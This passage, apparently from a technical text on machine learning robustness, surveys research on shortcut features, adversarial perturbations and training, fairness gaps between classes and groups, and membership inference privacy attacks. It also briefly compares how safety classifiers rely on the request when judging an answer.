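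A score of zero does not prove that a model has no shortcuts either, because a model that rarely flags text as unsafe will raise few false alarms. The largest version of ShieldGemma averaged an F1 of only 36% on six other safety tests, compared with 85% for LLaDA-Guard, Lek and colleagues' own model. LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the whole text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, then chooses the label that fits better. They designed it this way so that a few striking words would influence the verdict less.

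Another of their experiments tests reliance more directly by changing only the request. They showed the models 250 safe answers, each once after a safe request and once after an unsafe one, and asked them to judge the answer. The share of answers that Qwen3Guard called unsafe rose by 42 percentage points when the request was unsafe, compared with 31 points for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. Since the answers were identical in both cases, the change in request caused the extra false alarms.

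## Does one repair serve both fairness and security?

One repair can make a model both fairer and harder to fool if the shortcut is a visible feature that attackers can change. The two goals often conflict when the attacks are subtler. Training a model to resist those attacks can make it less fair, and some fairness methods make a model easier to attack.

Cases like the marker model give reason to hope that one repair can serve both fairness and security. The marker model fails whole groups of patients, and anyone can fool it by swapping a marker. Replacing it with the lung model solves both problems. Some researchers argue more generally that models are easy to attack because they rely on spurious correlations. If they are right, removing any shortcut should make a model both fairer and more secure.

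### Two kinds of attack

Swapping a marker changes one visible feature a lot. An adversarial perturbation instead changes the whole input very slightly, for example by moving each pixel at most 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. A person sees no difference, but the model's answer changes. The attacker has a budget ε, which researchers measure in three ways:

- ℓ1 adds up the sizes of all the changes.
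- ℓ2 takes the square root of the sum of their squares.
- ℓ∞ counts only the largest change to any one pixel or feature.

Adversarial training is the standard defence. For each training example, it searches for the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the model to lower the loss on the altered example:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

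### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that perturbations work because models use features that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature *f* is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation within the budget:

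$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\quad\text{robust: }\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A fragile feature is useful but not robust. To test whether such features matter, the researchers perturbed training pictures until an ordinary network put them in a different class, then relabeled them as that class. A picture that any person would call a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

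| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the last row, everything a person can see in the training pictures points to the wrong class, so the network must have learned from the perturbations. The features altered by the perturbations also predict the label in new pictures and are not just quirks of one network.

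However, a fragile feature is not necessarily spurious. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates fragile features that are entangled with robust ones from those that are independent artefacts of the dataset. In the pneumonia example, a model might use all four kinds of feature below:

| | Robust | Fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Core | The outline of a shadow on the lung | The fine texture of diseased tissue |
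| Spurious | The hospital's printed marker | A scanner's faint noise pattern |

Adversarial training discourages the use of features that small perturbations can change (the right-hand column), while shortcut removal targets spurious features (the bottom row). Scanner noise is the only feature that both target. A small perturbation can't erase a printed marker, so adversarial training doesn't train a model to ignore it.

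Later work has narrowed the original claim. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples could have other causes, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured one of them in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They call it an adversarial bug, a blind spot of one trained network that other networks with the same design and data don't share. After random flips, crops and similar changes to examples built to fool only one network, that network gave the correct answer for 85.7% of them, compared with 4.5% for ordinary adversarial examples. Weak attacks on an ordinary network often used bugs, while stronger ones mostly used predictive features.

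Crawford and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues had tried to remove fragile features from the training pictures. A model trained in the ordinary way on the cleaned pictures was 2.0% accurate under an attack of 8 brightness steps, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that the cleaned pictures still contained fragile features.

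In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute adversarial examples to superposition instead. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions to keep apart, so changing one feature disturbs others. The two accounts may be compatible. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training makes a network abandon fragile features, so fewer features have to share its dimensions. In an artificial dataset where the researchers knew which features were fragile, the network dropped exactly those.

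### How using more features weakens an attack

Adversarial training can even increase reliance on spurious features, according to Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. They study a linear model in which the outcome depends only on core features, plus noise *W*:

$$Y=\langle X,\theta^{\text{opt}}\rangle+W$$

The weights θ<sup>opt</sup> are zero for every spurious feature, but the spurious features in *X* are correlated with the core ones. All the features and the noise follow normal distributions. If an attacker can change the features by up to ε, the average squared error of a model with weights θ is:

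$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=\Big(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma_\theta^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

Here σ<sub>θ</sub> is the typical size of the model's error without an attack, and *p* specifies the norm used to measure the attacker's budget. The term ε‖θ‖<sub>q</sub> is the furthest an attacker can move the prediction. The weights θ<sup>opt</sup> are best without an attack, but under attack, weights with a larger σ<sub>θ</sub> can be better if their ‖θ‖<sub>q</sub> is smaller.

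Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature normally have almost the same value. A model can give the core feature a weight of 1, or give each a weight of 0.5, and its ordinary predictions will hardly differ. If the spurious feature is on a scale three times as large, it needs a weight of only 0.17 to contribute the same amount. The table shows how far an attacker with a budget of 1 can move each prediction.

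| Measure of the budget | Core feature only | Both features, same scale | Both, spurious scale three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

If the attack's size is limited in the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, an attacker who wants to change both features has to divide the budget between them, so a model that also uses the spurious feature is harder to fool. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every feature by the full amount at once. The spurious feature then helps only if its scale is larger than the causal feature's, because the same change is smaller relative to its scale.

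The theorem gives a formula for the error but doesn't show how much a model will rely on spurious features, so Moayeri and colleagues calculated the best weights for an example with two core and three spurious features. Reliance on the spurious features rose with the budget for ℓ1 and ℓ2, and for ℓ∞ when those features had a larger scale than the core ones. When they then broke the correlations, a model that used all five features consistently lost more accuracy than one that used only the core features.

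### Tests on 20 image models

Moayeri and colleagues looked for the same effect in 20 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet. They used two network designs, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, and five budgets for each, and compared these networks with ordinary ones of the same designs.

| Benchmark | What the test varies | ℓ2 networks | ℓ∞ networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Backgrounds from the same class or a random one | 9 of 10 relied more on backgrounds | 5 of 10 did |
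| Waterbirds | Usual or unusual backgrounds | 10 of 10 had a larger accuracy gap | 6 of 10 did |
| RIVAL10 | Noise on the object or the background | Relative sensitivity to the object fell | It also fell |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Noise on core or other regions | Relative sensitivity to core regions fell | It did not fall |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in unusual settings and positions | Accuracy fell more than expected | The same |

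On ImageNet-9, one network adversarially trained with large ℓ2 perturbations lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds came from random classes, while the ordinary network lost 9.7%. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on normal pictures, so the researchers divided each network's ObjectNet score by its ImageNet score. This ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. The same ratio for pictures with blur and similar damage, which affects objects and backgrounds alike, stayed roughly constant.

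The evidence is strong for ℓ2 and mixed for ℓ∞, where five out of ten is no better than chance. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the scale condition explains the difference, but they did not measure the scale of the backgrounds. ObjectNet also changes the angle of the objects, so its results don't isolate the effect of backgrounds.

They also added a shortcut on purpose by tinting most pictures from five CIFAR-10 classes slightly red and most from the other five slightly green, with the tints reversed for the rest. The more reliably the tint predicted which group of classes a picture came from, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same link between tint and class. Removing such a shortcut would make the network easier to fool with small perturbations, but leaving it in would help an attacker who could recolor the picture.

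### When perturbations reduce reliance on a shortcut

Adversarial training doesn't always strengthen shortcuts. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found exceptions in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* at a small perturbation budget of 0.01. They trained a linear classifier on artificial data with one core and one spurious feature, used it to perturb the data, and trained another classifier on the perturbed data. They then tested both classifiers on data in which the spurious feature was useless.

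The outcome depended on how strongly the spurious feature went with the label and on how clearly each feature separated the two classes. With ℓ∞ perturbations, accuracy could improve in two situations:

- The spurious link was only moderate, across a broad range of class separations.
- The link was strong, but the core feature separated the classes more clearly.

When the link was strong and the spurious feature separated the classes more clearly, both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations could make the classifier worse. The researchers found no consistent improvement with ℓ2.

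These exceptions fit the earlier theory quite well. An ℓ∞ attack moves both features by the same amount, which does more damage to the feature whose classes are closer together. If that is the spurious feature, the attack can lead the classifier to rely on it less. Wang and colleagues obtained similar results when they perturbed the data again at every training step, as adversarial training does. But they tested only linear classifiers on artificial data, and they acknowledge that it is hard to measure how well a feature separates the classes in real data. A developer therefore can't use these conditions to predict the result and has to test the trained model.

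### Unequal protection between classes

Adversarial training can also widen the gaps in accuracy between classes, even if every class has the same number of examples. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with these error rates for the two hardest and two easiest classes:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
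| Normal pictures, ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Normal pictures, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Under attack, ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Under attack, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

The cat class lost the most accuracy on normal pictures and gained the least protection. A face-recognition system could similarly protect some ethnic groups less than others.

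A simple example helps explain both this result and the opposite conflict, in which fairness weakens security. Suppose a model gives each case a score and uses a cutoff to separate two classes. Scores in the compact class average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and scores in the spread-out class average 6 with a standard deviation of 2. An attacker can shift any score by 1. Each cell below lists the error rate for the compact class, followed by the rate for the spread-out class.

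| Aim | Position of the line | Errors without an attack | Errors under attack | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | 2.00 | 2.3% / 2.3% | 15.9% / 6.7% | 11.3% |
| Fewest errors without an attack | 2.22 | 1.3% / 3.0% | 11.0% / 8.3% | 9.6% |
| Fewest errors under attack | 2.66 | 0.4% / 4.7% | 4.8% / 12.1% | 8.5% |

Preparing for the attack moves the line away from the compact class, where many scores lie close together, which raises the error rate of the harder class. Xu and colleagues prove that this happens in general for two normally distributed classes of this kind. Equalising the error rates moves the line back towards the compact class, where an attack can push more cases across it, and the rates are equal only when there is no attack.

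Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* that, under certain conditions, the line that gives groups equal errors also has the smallest average distance to the cases. They also trained networks on photographs of faces with a penalty for unequal losses between ethnic groups. A stronger penalty reduced the differences in loss but brought the decision boundary closer to the photographs on average. Errors caused by perturbations were up to 9% larger than without the penalty. They report similar results for methods that, like Group DRO, minimise the loss of the worst group. Capping the loss of any single example reduced the conflict between fairness and robustness, because badly misclassified examples then had less influence on the boundary.

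Whether more robust models are less fair also depends on how one measures the gap between classes. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, calculated how large a perturbation each class could provably withstand on average in 22 robust models. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and two of the five ImageNet models had a class with an average of zero. More robust models tended to have a larger gap between their best and worst classes, which Shah and colleagues interpret as a conflict between robustness and fairness.

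Their own figures can be read more favourably. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest average score also had the highest worst-class score, 0.335, while several of the least robust models scored below 0.05 on their worst class. Inequality relative to the average was generally lower in the more robust models, so much of the larger difference between classes may reflect higher scores overall.

Shortcuts may have little to do with these gaps between classes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) attributes them partly to similarity between classes, such as cats and dogs, and finds that it hardly mattered whether features were robust or fragile. Giving the weaker classes more weight in training lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

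### What a model reveals about its training data

Security also includes keeping the training data private. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. For a pneumonia model, a successful attack could reveal that the person was a patient at one of the hospitals.

*Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Pang and Mauw, 2025) used an attack that trains many imitation models, half with the record and half without it, and then checks which half the real model's confidence resembles more. The table shows the share of training examples the attack identified, with the false-positive rate held at about 3% for Waterbirds and 0.1% for the other datasets. The first number in each cell is for a group that follows the spurious link, and the second is for one that contradicts it.

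| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.12% / 30.91% | 3.12% / 31.06% | 3.13% / 33.20% |
| CelebA | 0.27% / 4.61% | 0.26% / 4.56% | 0.26% / 4.77% |
| MultiNLI | 5.88% / 8.26% | 5.73% / 9.08% | 5.86% / 7.78% |
| CivilComments | 0.10% / 0.44% | 0.14% / 0.43% | 0.12% / 0.32% |

On Waterbirds, the attack did little better than guessing for the larger group but was about ten times as successful for the smaller one. Both repairs improved worst-group accuracy without consistently reducing this vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to memorisation of the few examples that contradict the shortcut, which a new last layer leaves mostly in place. Memorisation of these examples was even higher with Group DRO than with ordinary training.

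The study doesn't separate the effect of the spurious link from the effect of rarity, because the exposed groups are also small. A fifth dataset, of satellite images in 62 classes, showed no such gap. When the researchers merged its classes into four, a gap appeared because the attack became less successful for most groups but not for the most exposed one.

Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one example, could protect the worst group on CelebA but reduced accuracy somewhat. It made no significant difference on Waterbirds. Cresswell (2025) explains in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that differential privacy can also create new unfairness, because limiting each example's influence holds back learning from rare or difficult groups the most.

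Evidence on whether adversarial training harms privacy is mixed. Cresswell cites a study in which all six defences against perturbations made membership inference more successful, but Zhang and colleagues note that later work with a better test contradicted the study's findings.

### Which repairs can be shared

One repair can address both fairness and security when the same visible feature causes both problems. For example, adding copies of the films with swapped markers to the training data should reduce the errors at both hospitals and make the swap less useful to an attacker. Developers should still test whether swapping the markers changes the model's predictions, since better group accuracy doesn't prove that the model ignores the marker.

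The other repairs need separate tests. After adversarial training, a developer should check the model's reliance on large spurious features, such as backgrounds, and its error rates by group. After a fairness penalty or Group DRO, the developer should measure each group's accuracy under small perturbations. These tests don't measure how well the model protects its training data, which requires a membership inference test for each group.
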